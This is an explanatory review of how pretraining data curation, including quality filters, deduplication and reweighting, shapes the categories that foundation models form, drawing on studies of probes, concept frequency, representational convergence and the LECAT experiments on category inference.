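# How pretraining data curation shapes the categories that foundation models use

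## What a model's categories are and what data curation does

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or sorting photographs. Most of the training text comes from the public web, and developers never use everything they collect. They discard pages, remove duplicates and decide how often the model will see the rest. These choices, called data curation, determine how many examples of each kind of person, thing or subject the model learns from, which can affect the categories it forms.

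The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that scores web pages for educational value. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied it to 200 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion, or 15%. Encyclopedia-style articles rose from 3.6% of the text to 15.2%, so the filter kept about 63% of that material. Comment sections and discussion forums fell from 8.3% to 4.4%, with only about 8% of their text kept. Pages about family, friends and relationships dropped from 4.8% to 1.3%. Training on the filtered text therefore exposes a model to plenty of writing about people who have encyclopedia entries, but far less writing by people discussing everyday matters such as cars or divorce.

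Other filters select for different kinds of text. When Wettig and colleagues ran the DCLM project's filter on the same text, the share of comment sections and forums rose to 12.4%. *AboutMe* (2024), which grouped websites by how their creators describe themselves, found that filters kept and removed pages at different rates depending on the creator's interests. Within a given topic, most of the filters scored individuals higher on average than organizations, which one would not expect from the FineWeb-Edu case.

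### How a foundation model comes about

A language model starts as a network of parameters, numbers that developers set at random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers train the model to predict each next token in an enormous general dataset, adjusting its parameters slightly after every error. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples and preferences.

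*K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on a family of six open language models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on about 1.9 trillion more in midtraining, a short final stage of pretraining for which developers pick the data more carefully. In post-training, its developers rewarded it for succeeding at tasks in five domains, such as search and scientific reasoning, and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. *K2-Horizon* states that pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. This is the main reason to look for the origin of the model's categories in pretraining.

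A model represents each image or passage as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that items the model treats as similar lie close together. For example, the embeddings of two dahlia photographs will usually be closer to each other than to the embedding of a truck photograph. A category here is a group of things that the model treats alike, not an entry in a list that someone wrote into the network. It must show up in the embeddings, in other internal activity, or in what the model does.

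To look for it inside, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity while leaving the model itself untouched. The commonest sort is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes it as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the list of numbers at some layer of the model, *W* and *b* are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and *g* turns the resulting scores into a prediction *ŷ*. If the probe can tell dahlias from roses in photographs it has not seen before, then the difference between them is present in *h*.

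### Three tests for using a category

"The model has the category dahlia" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The probe test checks whether a probe can read the category from the model's internal activity. It is the easiest test to run and to over-interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. A probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and measure how well the probe predicts them. A stricter check is to alter the information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. *Representation in large language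 models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, requires this kind of evidence before counting an internal state as a representation.

The output test checks whether a model uses a category by default. For example, the model might answer "dahlia" when shown a dahlia and asked what it is, or group the dahlias together when asked to sort pictures.

The inference test is whether membership in a category supports conclusions about new members. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) uses the example of airplanes. Someone who knows that airplanes are fast will expect a red airplane to be fast, even if they have never thought about red ones, but won't expect an airplane with a broken engine to be fast. A model that has only memorized the sentence "airplanes are fast" may get that sentence right but wrongly conclude that an airplane with a broken engine is fast.

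Some models pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested LLaVA1.5-7B, an early model that answers questions about pictures, on photographs of 102 types of flower. A linear probe on the model's last layer picked the right type 96.2% of the time. When the researchers asked the model what was in the photograph, its answer contained the right name 5.9% of the time. Giving it the full list of 102 names to choose from raised that to 10.2%.

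The set-up explains only part of the gap. The probe had learned from labelled flower photographs, while the model had to produce the exact name unaided. But when Zhang and colleagues also trained the small component that connects LLaVA's image encoder to its language model, using flower photographs with their names, naming accuracy rose to 97.6%. The model already contained the distinctions between flowers but had not been trained enough to put them into words. The researchers traced this to the training data. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, the model named a class more accurately the more often that class had appeared in its training after the image encoder and the language model were joined.

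Models newer than LLaVA1.5 have narrowed the gap with their image encoders but not closed it. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) gave 15 of these newer models five-way multiple-choice questions about flowers, pets, food and everyday objects. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its image encoder scored 86.7% on its own. The best of the 15 trailed its encoder by 4.6 points.

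*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-2B could match computer-generated squiggles that have no names. The model's direct answers were right 29.0% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but comparing its internal activity for each shape gave the right match 74.2% of the time. This comparison used no trained probe, so probe training can't explain the higher accuracy. For familiar shapes with names, such as stars and circles, the gap between the two methods nearly disappeared when the model could reason in words before answering.

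A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model lacks a category. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which a model answered correctly at least 93% of the time, although no linear probe got above 67%. Several of these concepts concerned a small part of a person, such as the hair, and averaging the activity over the whole person may have made the signal too weak for the probes to detect.

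On the inference test, Mun and colleagues found that models of every size they tried were weak at adjusting to context, and that larger models were no better at it. A model that adjusts should rate "fast" as a more likely continuation after a mention of airplanes with strong engines than after the word "airplanes" alone. The smallest model (14 million parameters) made this kind of adjustment for 81.9% of 199 category-feature pairs, while a model with 32 billion parameters did so for 49.7%, no better than chance. Some of that drop could be a ceiling effect, because the score can't rise further once the feature is already the model's first guess.

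### The steps of curation

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, set out the steps for text in roughly the order in which developers apply them. With collection put at the front, a typical pipeline looks like this:

1. Collection. Developers gather raw material, above all from Common Crawl, a public archive that held around 250 billion web pages in late 2023. They increasingly generate text as well: about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic.
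2. Language identification. A fast classifier guesses each page's language from short runs of letters, and pages in unwanted languages go. A strict threshold for English can also remove English dialects, African-American English among them.
3. Rule-based filters. Simple counts catch junk, for instance pages with fewer than 50 words or pages where one repeated line makes up over 30% of the text.
4. Quality classifiers. A small model scores each document by its likeness to text that someone has chosen as good, and low scorers drop out. Style can sway the score: Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, raised it by rewriting pages to look like Wikipedia while telling the rewriting model to keep the information the same.
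5. Safety filters. Word lists or classifiers remove pornography, abuse and, in some pipelines, dangerous technical knowledge.
6. Deduplication. Software finds copies and near-copies and removes the extras.
7. Selection and reweighting. Developers decide how often the model will see each remaining kind of data. For images they may use a trusted seed dataset to pull similar pictures out of a large raw pool.

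Real pipelines change this order. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline from Marin, an open project, that starts from 152 existing datasets and removes duplicates before scoring anything for quality. Removing duplicates eliminated 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents. The pipeline then sorts the rest into 40 topics and five quality bands, and the team runs about a thousand small training experiments to estimate which mix of the resulting 200 buckets gives the best benchmark scores. The amount of training data on each topic is a by-product of that search.

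*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes filters that define what to remove and keep the rest, as most rule-based and safety filters do, from filters that define what to keep and remove the rest, as quality classifiers do. The difference matters for rare categories. A spam filter is fairly unlikely to remove an unusual kind of page, but a filter that looks for resemblance to a reference collection is much more likely to, because the collection may contain nothing like it.

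### How filtering changes a category's share

The effect of any filter on the make-up of a dataset comes down to one formula. Let *p* be a category's share of the corpus before filtering and *k* its retention rate, the fraction of it that the filter keeps. Out of *N* tokens, category *c* starts with *N p_c* and ends with *N p_c k_c*. Dividing by everything that survives, *N* cancels, and the new share is

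$$p'_c = \frac{p_c k_c}{\sum_j p_j k_j}$$

where the sum runs over all categories, including *c* itself.

Suppose a topic makes up 2% of a corpus, and a filter keeps 10% of the topic's text and 30% of everything else. The filter keeps 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 of the corpus from the topic and 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294 from the rest, so the topic's share falls to 0.002 / 0.296, or about 0.68%. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, the topic shrinks from 20 billion tokens to 2 billion. A random sample of the same final size, 296 billion tokens, would have held nearly 6 billion tokens on the topic, about three times as many.

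A filter changes a category's share only if it keeps that category at a different rate from the rest of the data. A filter that discards 90% of every category leaves all shares unchanged, and a category can lose many of its pages and still gain share. In the FineWeb-Edu case, encyclopedia-style articles lost over a third of their text but more than quadrupled their share. Retention rates multiply along a pipeline. If three successive steps each keep our 2% topic at 70% of the rate for everything else, the topic ends at about 0.7%, almost the same as after the single harsh filter, even though each step might look tolerable when checked alone. The same formula holds for reweighting, where *k* is the average number of times the model sees each item and can be more than one.

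All of this describes the data, and changing the data does not necessarily change the model. In a run of 15.1 trillion tokens, a share of 0.68% is still about 100 billion tokens, which may be ample for learning the category. The model may also learn much about the category from pages on other topics. The only way to find out is to train models on the different datasets and compare them.

Wettig and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on pages chosen at random, except that the shares of topics and formats matched those a quality filter had produced. With FineWeb-Edu's shares, the models recovered 84% of the filter's average gain on nine question-answering benchmarks. With the DCLM filter's shares they recovered 35%, so most of that filter's effect came from which pages it picked within each topic and format. A table of shares before and after filtering can therefore capture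 most of what one filter does to a model and miss most of what another does, though benchmark scores give little direct evidence of how a model groups people or things. *LECAT* adds a complication for categories, because it finds that what a model can do with "airplanes are fast" depends on how its training text words the point as well as on how often it mentions airplanes.

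## How training examples turn into categories

A filter changes how many examples of each thing a model sees, but this affects the model's categories only if the number of examples affects what it learns. The clearest account of this effect concerns a network far simpler than any foundation model. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how that network learns, partly to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

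### Strong distinctions come first

The network's input, *x*, names an item such as a canary. Its output, *ŷ*, is a list of predicted properties, such as flying or having petals. Two layers of weights connect them:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

After each item, training adjusts both layers slightly to reduce the squared error in the predicted properties. What the network learns depends on the data through a single table, Σ, which records how strongly each property goes with each item. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum of patterns:

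$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

Here *v* places every item along one distinction, for example with animals at one end and plants at the other, and *u* lists the properties that go with each end. The singular value *s* measures how much of the table the distinction accounts for. Saxe and colleagues showed that the network picks up each distinction separately, in a time of about

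$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where *τ* depends on the learning rate and *ε* is the tiny strength from which every distinction starts. The logarithm changes slowly, so a distinction with half the singular value takes roughly twice as long.

The four items in their example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, such as growing. The two animals also move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Each item has three properties, and shares two with its nearest relative and one with each of the others. The square of a singular value is the sum of these numbers, counted as positive for items on the same side of a distinction and negative for items on opposite sides. This gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for what all four share, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for canary against salmon and for oak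 against rose. The singular value is therefore about 1.73 for animals against plants and 1 for canary against salmon, so the network should separate animals from plants in about 58% of the time it needs to tell the canary from the salmon.

Now keep the animals as they are and show each plant a tenth as often. Multiplying the plants' columns by 0.1 and splitting the table again gives these singular values:

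| Pattern | Equal numbers | Plants a tenth as common |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share (when plants are rare, what the animals share) | 2.65 | 2.24 |
| Animals against plants (when plants are rare, what the plants share) | 1.73 | 0.20 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The network now takes about five times as long to learn what the plants have in common as it takes to learn to tell the canary from the salmon, and ten times as long to learn to tell the oak from the rose. If training stops in between, the network can tell the two animals apart but not the two plants. It also applies the pattern it learned from the animals to the plants, so it predicts "moves" for an oak about as strongly as "grows". Saxe and colleagues found a similar temporary error even with equal numbers of examples. Partway through training, the network's prediction that the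 canary can fly partly carries over to the salmon.

These figures are approximate because the time formula assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and equally common. When some plants are rare, the singular values give only each pattern's initial growth rate.

A category can also drop out altogether. For separate categories buried in noise, Saxe and colleagues derived a coherence score:

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

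The category contains *K_o* of the *N_o* items and *K_f* of the *N_f* properties. Each of its properties appears in a member with probability *p*, and *q* is the background rate. If *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and the first fraction in the formula for *C* equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a *C* of 1.26. Deleting half of the category's items lowers *C* to 0.64. Deleting half of all 1,000 items at random leaves the category's share about the same but still lowers *C* to 0.89, so the absolute number of examples matters as well as the share.

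It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a foundation model. The network is linear, starts with almost no knowledge, learns slowly and receives ready-made lists of properties. Saxe and colleagues note that their solution fails for a network that already has substantial knowledge, so it can't be applied to post-training. A delay in learning a distinction may also make no difference if training goes on long enough. However, an earlier nonlinear network trained on plants and animals went through the same stages, separating the two kingdoms first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Architecture matters even among linear networks, since one with a single layer of weights instead of two learns strong and weak distinctions at about the same time.

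### Categories from the company words keep

Language models learn from running text, where nobody supplies a list of properties. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived much the same order, from broad to fine, using only how often words appear near each other. For words *i* and *j* they compute

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

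where *P_ij* is the chance of finding the two words close together and *P_i* and *P_j* are the frequencies of each word. *M* is positive when the words meet more often than chance would bring about. WordNet is a database that arranges nouns into kinds and sub-kinds, and words that are close in it do meet more often. The excess falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

From this, Nava and Wyart proved that in the embeddings of word2vec, an early model of single words, the strongest directions separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker directions separate finer ones. They found this pattern in real word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model, uses to choose its next word.

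Since *M* divides by how common each word is, words don't get lower scores just because their topic is rare. A filter that removed nine in ten pages about plants at random would leave the plant words at least as closely tied to each other as before, though there would be less text to learn those ties from. But a filter that removed gardening forums and kept furniture catalogues would change the words that "oak" appears with, and so where "oak" lies among the embeddings.

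### Clusters of linked images

Many vision models learn from unlabelled photographs. In contrastive learning, developers make altered copies of each photograph by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. Training then pulls the embeddings of copies of the same photograph together and pushes those of different photographs apart. Nothing in this procedure identifies two different photographs as both showing bulldogs.

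HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, explained how the bulldogs can end up together anyway. Treat every possible altered copy as a point, and link two points if the same photograph could have produced both. Two very different French bulldogs probably have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldog pictures joins them. Links between dogs and cats are very rare. The graph therefore has dense regions with thin connections between them, and a contrastive model can find these regions. HaoChen and colleagues studied the loss

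$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{-})\big)^2\big]$$

where *f(x)* is the embedding of a copy, *x⁺* is another copy of the same photograph and *x⁻* is a copy of one picked at random. They proved that minimizing this loss amounts to spectral clustering, an older method that cuts a graph where its links are thinnest. A linear probe can then recover the true classes with little error, provided that few links cross between classes and that the embedding has more dimensions than the graph has separate clusters.

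On this account, the data help determine the boundaries between categories. If a filter removes the intermediate pictures that join two groups of bulldogs, one cluster can become two. The proof concerns every photograph that could exist, but a real dataset is only a sample. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) examine the case of limited data in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. When alterations are mild, few samples overlap, so each natural group splits into small pieces, and more samples are needed to connect them. In their five-class simulation, milder alterations required more samples to reach the same result, while alterations strong enough to link different classes limited the result regardless of the amount of data. A rare breed might therefore split into several small clusters well before it disappeared from the dataset.

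Captions also create links between images. CLIP, a widely used type of image-text model, learns to place each image near its own caption, so photographs with similar captions tend to end up near each other. Curation therefore includes how captions are worded. Balestriero and LeCun point out that literal descriptions mostly connect texts about the same scene, whereas alt-text, the short text that website owners attach to images, can connect unrelated scenes through a shared brand name.

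### How often a concept appears

These theories suggest that the number of training examples matters. The broadest measurement comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets appeared in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. Most of the concepts were objects, such as goldfish, but some were activities, such as brushing teeth. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

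Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a concept with *n* examples,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

so every tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, *b*. If the same line describes what happens when a filter removes examples, then keeping a tenth of a concept's images costs *b* points whether the concept began with ten million images or ten thousand. And since retention rates multiply along a pipeline, the losses from successive filters would add up.

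Udandarao and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that common concepts do well only because the training data contain near-matches to the test images. They looked at CLIP models trained on a set of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the test images had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. The second was that the line depends on the usual mix of concepts in training data. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix.

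Researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts in pretraining data, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed to shrink as models got larger.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not train models that differed only in how often they saw one concept. A tropical kingbird, for example, is both rare on the web and hard to tell from other kingbirds, so either could explain low accuracy. The plotted results are averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, which hides how far individual concepts fall from the line. Accuracy here also means matching a picture to the right name, and a model can fail at that and still tell the things apart, as LLaVA's trouble with flower names showed.

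Later studies have extended the finding to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on images that combined objects it had seen only separately in pretraining, and found that the objects' individual counts still predicted performance. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used computer-generated images of paired concepts. A CLIP model's accuracy tracked how much more often than chance the two concepts had appeared together in its training captions, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. Making the model larger helped only a little. CLIP's performance on a concept therefore depends on which other concepts appear with it as well as how often it appears, as Nava and Wyart's theory would suggest for words.

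### Whether models converge anyway

Curation would matter much less if models formed the same categories whatever data they saw. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations approach a single shared picture of the world as the models grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The main evidence was that stronger language models had embeddings more like those of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images.

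The test used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, the researchers measured the overlap between the image's ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more candidates, and the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed much higher, between 35% and 62%, so the larger pool alone can't explain the drop.

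The vision and language models still agreed on broad kinds. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the pool, to 1% of all candidates, the overlap stayed steady. With a small pool, both models may pair a car with another car because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100–250 words. Recent language models also departed from the original trend, becoming more capable on reasoning and knowledge tests without becoming much more similar to the vision model DINOv2.

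*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis, concluding that vision and language models represent meaning in similar ways, including subtle distinctions that match human judgments. This is compatible with the collapse in overlap, because two models can match people's judgments about many pictures and still rank millions of near neighbours differently.

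Some similarity between models may also not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a score that equals 1 for identical representations (up to rotation and scale). Models with random weights scored 0.864, and trained models scored 0.612. On this measure, shared architecture makes models similar before training, and training makes them less similar.

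The best evidence for convergence probably comes from comparing language models with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them detailed captions of ImageNet pictures and compared how each model ordered the pictures within a class. Even across model families, the orderings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, although different companies had built the models and their training data surely differed.

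But the training data may not have differed much. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept counts across four image-caption datasets with very different sizes and curation methods, and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97. Almost any dataset that developers draw from the web seems to contain a similar mix of concepts. If language datasets are also this similar, agreement between models trained on them is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer removed most of a category from its data.

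Balestriero and LeCun's mathematical work supports the same conclusion. They proved that, in an idealized setting, separately trained models learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if the pairs of examples that training pulls together link the same states of the world. The more these pairs differ between models, the more the embeddings can differ. Convergence in that setting depends on the training pairs matching, so it isn't evidence that data are unimportant.

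### Changing one thing at a time

The case for the training objective, the task a model trains on, has broader support. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the models grouped by objective. Those trained on captions resembled one another, and most of those trained on images alone formed a separate cluster. Grouping by architecture or size showed no such pattern. But comparing these existing models can't fully separate the influence of objective from that of data, because the two overlapped heavily. For example, only caption-trained models had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, had learned from class labels.

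Balestriero and LeCun did vary them separately. They trained a small text model in three ways on the same descriptions of 2.16 million web images, then measured its overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024-pair test:

- Predicting the next token gave an overlap of 7.1%.
- Matching two partly hidden versions of the same text gave 5.3%.
- Matching different descriptions of the same image gave 10.8%.

Changing the data also had a large effect. The same model, still trained to match different descriptions of the same image but on a much smaller set of Flickr photo captions, reached only 3.4%. This comparison changes both the amount and the kind of text. Koepke and colleagues' results also suggest that the 1,024-pair test mostly picks up broad categories. The experiment shows that data and objective are hard to separate, because matching different descriptions requires several descriptions of each image,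 and an AI captioning model had written two of the three.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compares a public training set with a curated version of it, keeping the architecture, training recipe and computing budget fixed. At 2 billion parameters, curation raised average accuracy on 20 benchmarks by 11.7 percentage points. The gain was 15.4 points on the 11 benchmarks whose task formats had informed the curation and 7.2 on the other nine. Much of the 15.4-point gain came from tasks that involve locating things in a picture, and the gain on the other seven of those 11 benchmarks was 4.8 points. The curated set also included newly generated examples, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to removing and reweighting data. The image encoder had already been trained, so it is unclear how much the model's visual categories changed.

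In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) take the results of LingBot-Vision, their vision model with about 1.1 billion parameters, as a sign that its gains come from the training objective rather than from better data. Training hides parts of each image, always including the parts that contain edges, and the model must work out both the missing content and the geometry of the edges. LingBot-Vision trained on 161 million images, about a tenth as many as DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, yet it matched or beat much larger models on several tasks that require detailed spatial information. It was also the most accurate of the models compared on NYU-Depth v2, a test of judging distances in indoor scenes.

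The comparison with DINOv3 doesn't establish that, because the models differ in data, objective and size. A smaller dataset can also be better for the purpose. Fu and colleagues chose their images from a pool of 2 billion, largely by searching for pictures that resembled trusted seed datasets, including NYU-Depth v2.

The smaller experiment is more informative because it held the data fixed. With ImageNet as the training set, adding the edge objective raised accuracy on the distance test from 81.4% to 84.7%, and accuracy at classifying images by their nearest neighbours from 81.6% to 82.0%. The edge objective clearly improved how well the model located surfaces, but barely changed how well it grouped objects by kind.

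## How the wording of text shapes category knowledge in language models

LingBot-Vision's developers held the data fixed and changed the training objective. Mun and colleagues did the reverse with language, training the same small network on stories that expressed one piece of category knowledge in different ways. They also looked for the same effects in larger models trained on web text. Both parts of the study use LECAT, their framework for the inference test.

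### Scoring a category in context

LECAT gives a model the start of a sentence, *x*, such as "Airplanes are", and measures how close a target word, *y*, such as "fast", comes to being the model's first choice. The score is a log-probability gap:

$$G(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_{\max} \mid x)$$

where *y_max* is the token to which the model gives the highest probability. *G* is 0 when the target is the first choice and negative otherwise. Changing the start of the sentence changes the score, as in this example with invented probabilities:

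| Context | Start of sentence | "fast" | Likeliest word | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Airplanes with strong engines are | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Base | Airplanes are | 10% | 20% | −0.69 |
| Irrelevant | Red airplanes are | 9% | 20% | −0.80 |
| Weakening | Airplanes with broken engines are | 2% | 30% | −2.71 |
| Contradicting | Slow airplanes are | 1% | 40% | −3.69 |

These scores fall in the order that Mun and colleagues expect from a model that uses the category flexibly:

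$$G_{\text{str}} > G_{\text{base}} \gtrsim G_{\text{irr}} > G_{\text{weak}} > G_{\text{con}}$$

The comparison between the base and irrelevant contexts allows a small tolerance, because being red should not affect speed. Each pair of neighbouring contexts forms one test. The pass rate is the share of cases in which the model scores the two contexts in the right order, and guessing would give about 50%.

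### Pass rates in existing models

Mun and colleagues ran these tests on 199 category-feature pairs. They took 100 from earlier studies of people: 50 about ordinary objects (lemons are yellow), 34 national stereotypes and 16 gender stereotypes. The other 99 used features that the models tended to produce, so pigs are paired once with "pink" and once with "intelligent". They tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. Both families have public training text.

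Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The pass rate for base against irrelevant contexts rose from 71.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 95.5% at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For strengthening contexts, the pass rate fell to chance level as model size increased, as described earlier. Models of every size scored irrelevant contexts above weakening ones at a rate close to chance, between 44.7% and 58.3%.

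The models did worst on the comparison between weakening and contradicting contexts, passing only 10.1% to 24.1% of the time. This is far below chance, so they systematically favored the wrong answer. The antonym in the contradicting sentence may be one cause. "Slow" and "fast" often appear near each other, so mentioning one may make the other more likely, regardless of what the sentence means. Some of the weakening contexts are also doubtful. For example, "Pigs under red lights are pink" is classed as weakening, although a red light would make a pig look pinker.

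### Five ways to express a category

To connect these results with the training data, Mun and colleagues distinguished five forms that category knowledge can take in text:

- **Repetition** states the rule with nothing added, as when a glossary defines a skyscraper as a tall building.
- **Instances** describe particular members that have the feature along with unrelated attributes, such as a woman who is calm, collected and empathetic.
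- **Exceptions** describe a member that lacks the feature without explaining why, such as a small moose.
- **Strengthening contexts** give a reason why the feature applies, such as daily deliveries of charcoal that keep the ovens hot.
- **Weakening contexts** give a reason why it doesn't, such as rust on a blunt knife.

A language model sorted up to 4,000 excerpts per pair into these forms, but the mix of forms barely predicted how well the tested models handled the pair. Only two correlations were significant after correction for multiple testing. In OLMo 3 32B, pairs with a larger share of strengthening contexts had higher pass rates (*r* = 0.16). In Pythia 12B, pass rates were higher for pairs whose category and feature appeared in the same documents more often than chance (*r* = 0.13). Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between pairs.

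The correlations for repetition were negative at every size but never significant. Individual cases are consistent with repetition doing harm but can't establish it. For example, two of the pairs that models handled worst were blueberries being rich in antioxidants and hamsters being nocturnal. Plain repetition made up 67% of the excerpts for blueberries and 40% for hamsters, compared with medians of about 1% across all pairs.

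### Valins and pezzdens

The causal evidence comes from a model with 68 million parameters. Mun and colleagues started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and filtered out the words "poor" and "fast". They then mixed in generated stories about two invented categories: valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. Each training set expressed the categories in a different way. The table gives average pass rates over the last quarter of training for four of the six sets:

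| Stories about the category | Strengthening above base | Base at least level with irrelevant | Irrelevant above weakening | Weakening above contradicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Instances only | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Both kinds of context | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| All forms, easy to hard | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

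A random mixture of all the forms had the best average, 0.51, and exceptions alone had the worst, about 0.41.

Repetition and context have opposite effects. A model trained only on repeated statements that valins are poor applied this to short valins as readily as to valins in general (0.90), but almost never raised its score for "poor" when the valins had no money (0.03). Training on contexts lowered the first figure to 0.35 and raised the second to 0.62. The models' stories also differed. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a valin", the repetition model soon made the valin poor, while the model trained on all forms in order wrote about Nira, who was not poor and had a big, shiny car.

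Part of the 0.03 is probably the ceiling effect again, since by the end of training the repetition model's most likely next word after "The valins are" was already "poor". The structure of the test sentences may also matter, because the irrelevant contexts add one adjective ("short valins"), while the strengthening and weaknening ones insert a whole phrase ("valins with a lot of coins"). A model trained only on bare statements could score any sentence with a longer phrase lower, which would explain how the repetition model got 0.87 on weakening contexts without having been trained on any.

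The mixture's advantage is also uncertain. Its average of 0.51 is about what guessing would give, and only 0.04 higher than the average for repetition. The models trained on mixtures went through a larger set of stories once, while the others went through smaller sets four times, so the effect of varied forms can't be separated from the effect of more varied text. The reported error ranges describe variation between saved stages of training, and a new run could differ by more. The experiment used only two invented categories and one tiny network, so it provides good evidence that wording matters but doesn't show how much it matters in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

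Experiments on facts give some independent evidence that varied wording helps. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had read invented facts only as plain statements never produced them correctly when asked for them in list form. Writing 5% of the other facts in the forms that requests take raised accuracy on the facts left as plain statements to 38%, and writing 20% that way raised it to 74%. Paraphrasing the same 5% as further statements gave an accuracy of only 0.3%, so the kind of variety matters.

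*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching 20 invented facts, one after another, to a trained model with 4 billion parameters. After being taught the last fact, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the earlier facts if it had learned from varied examples, and 2.9% if it had learned from repeated statements.

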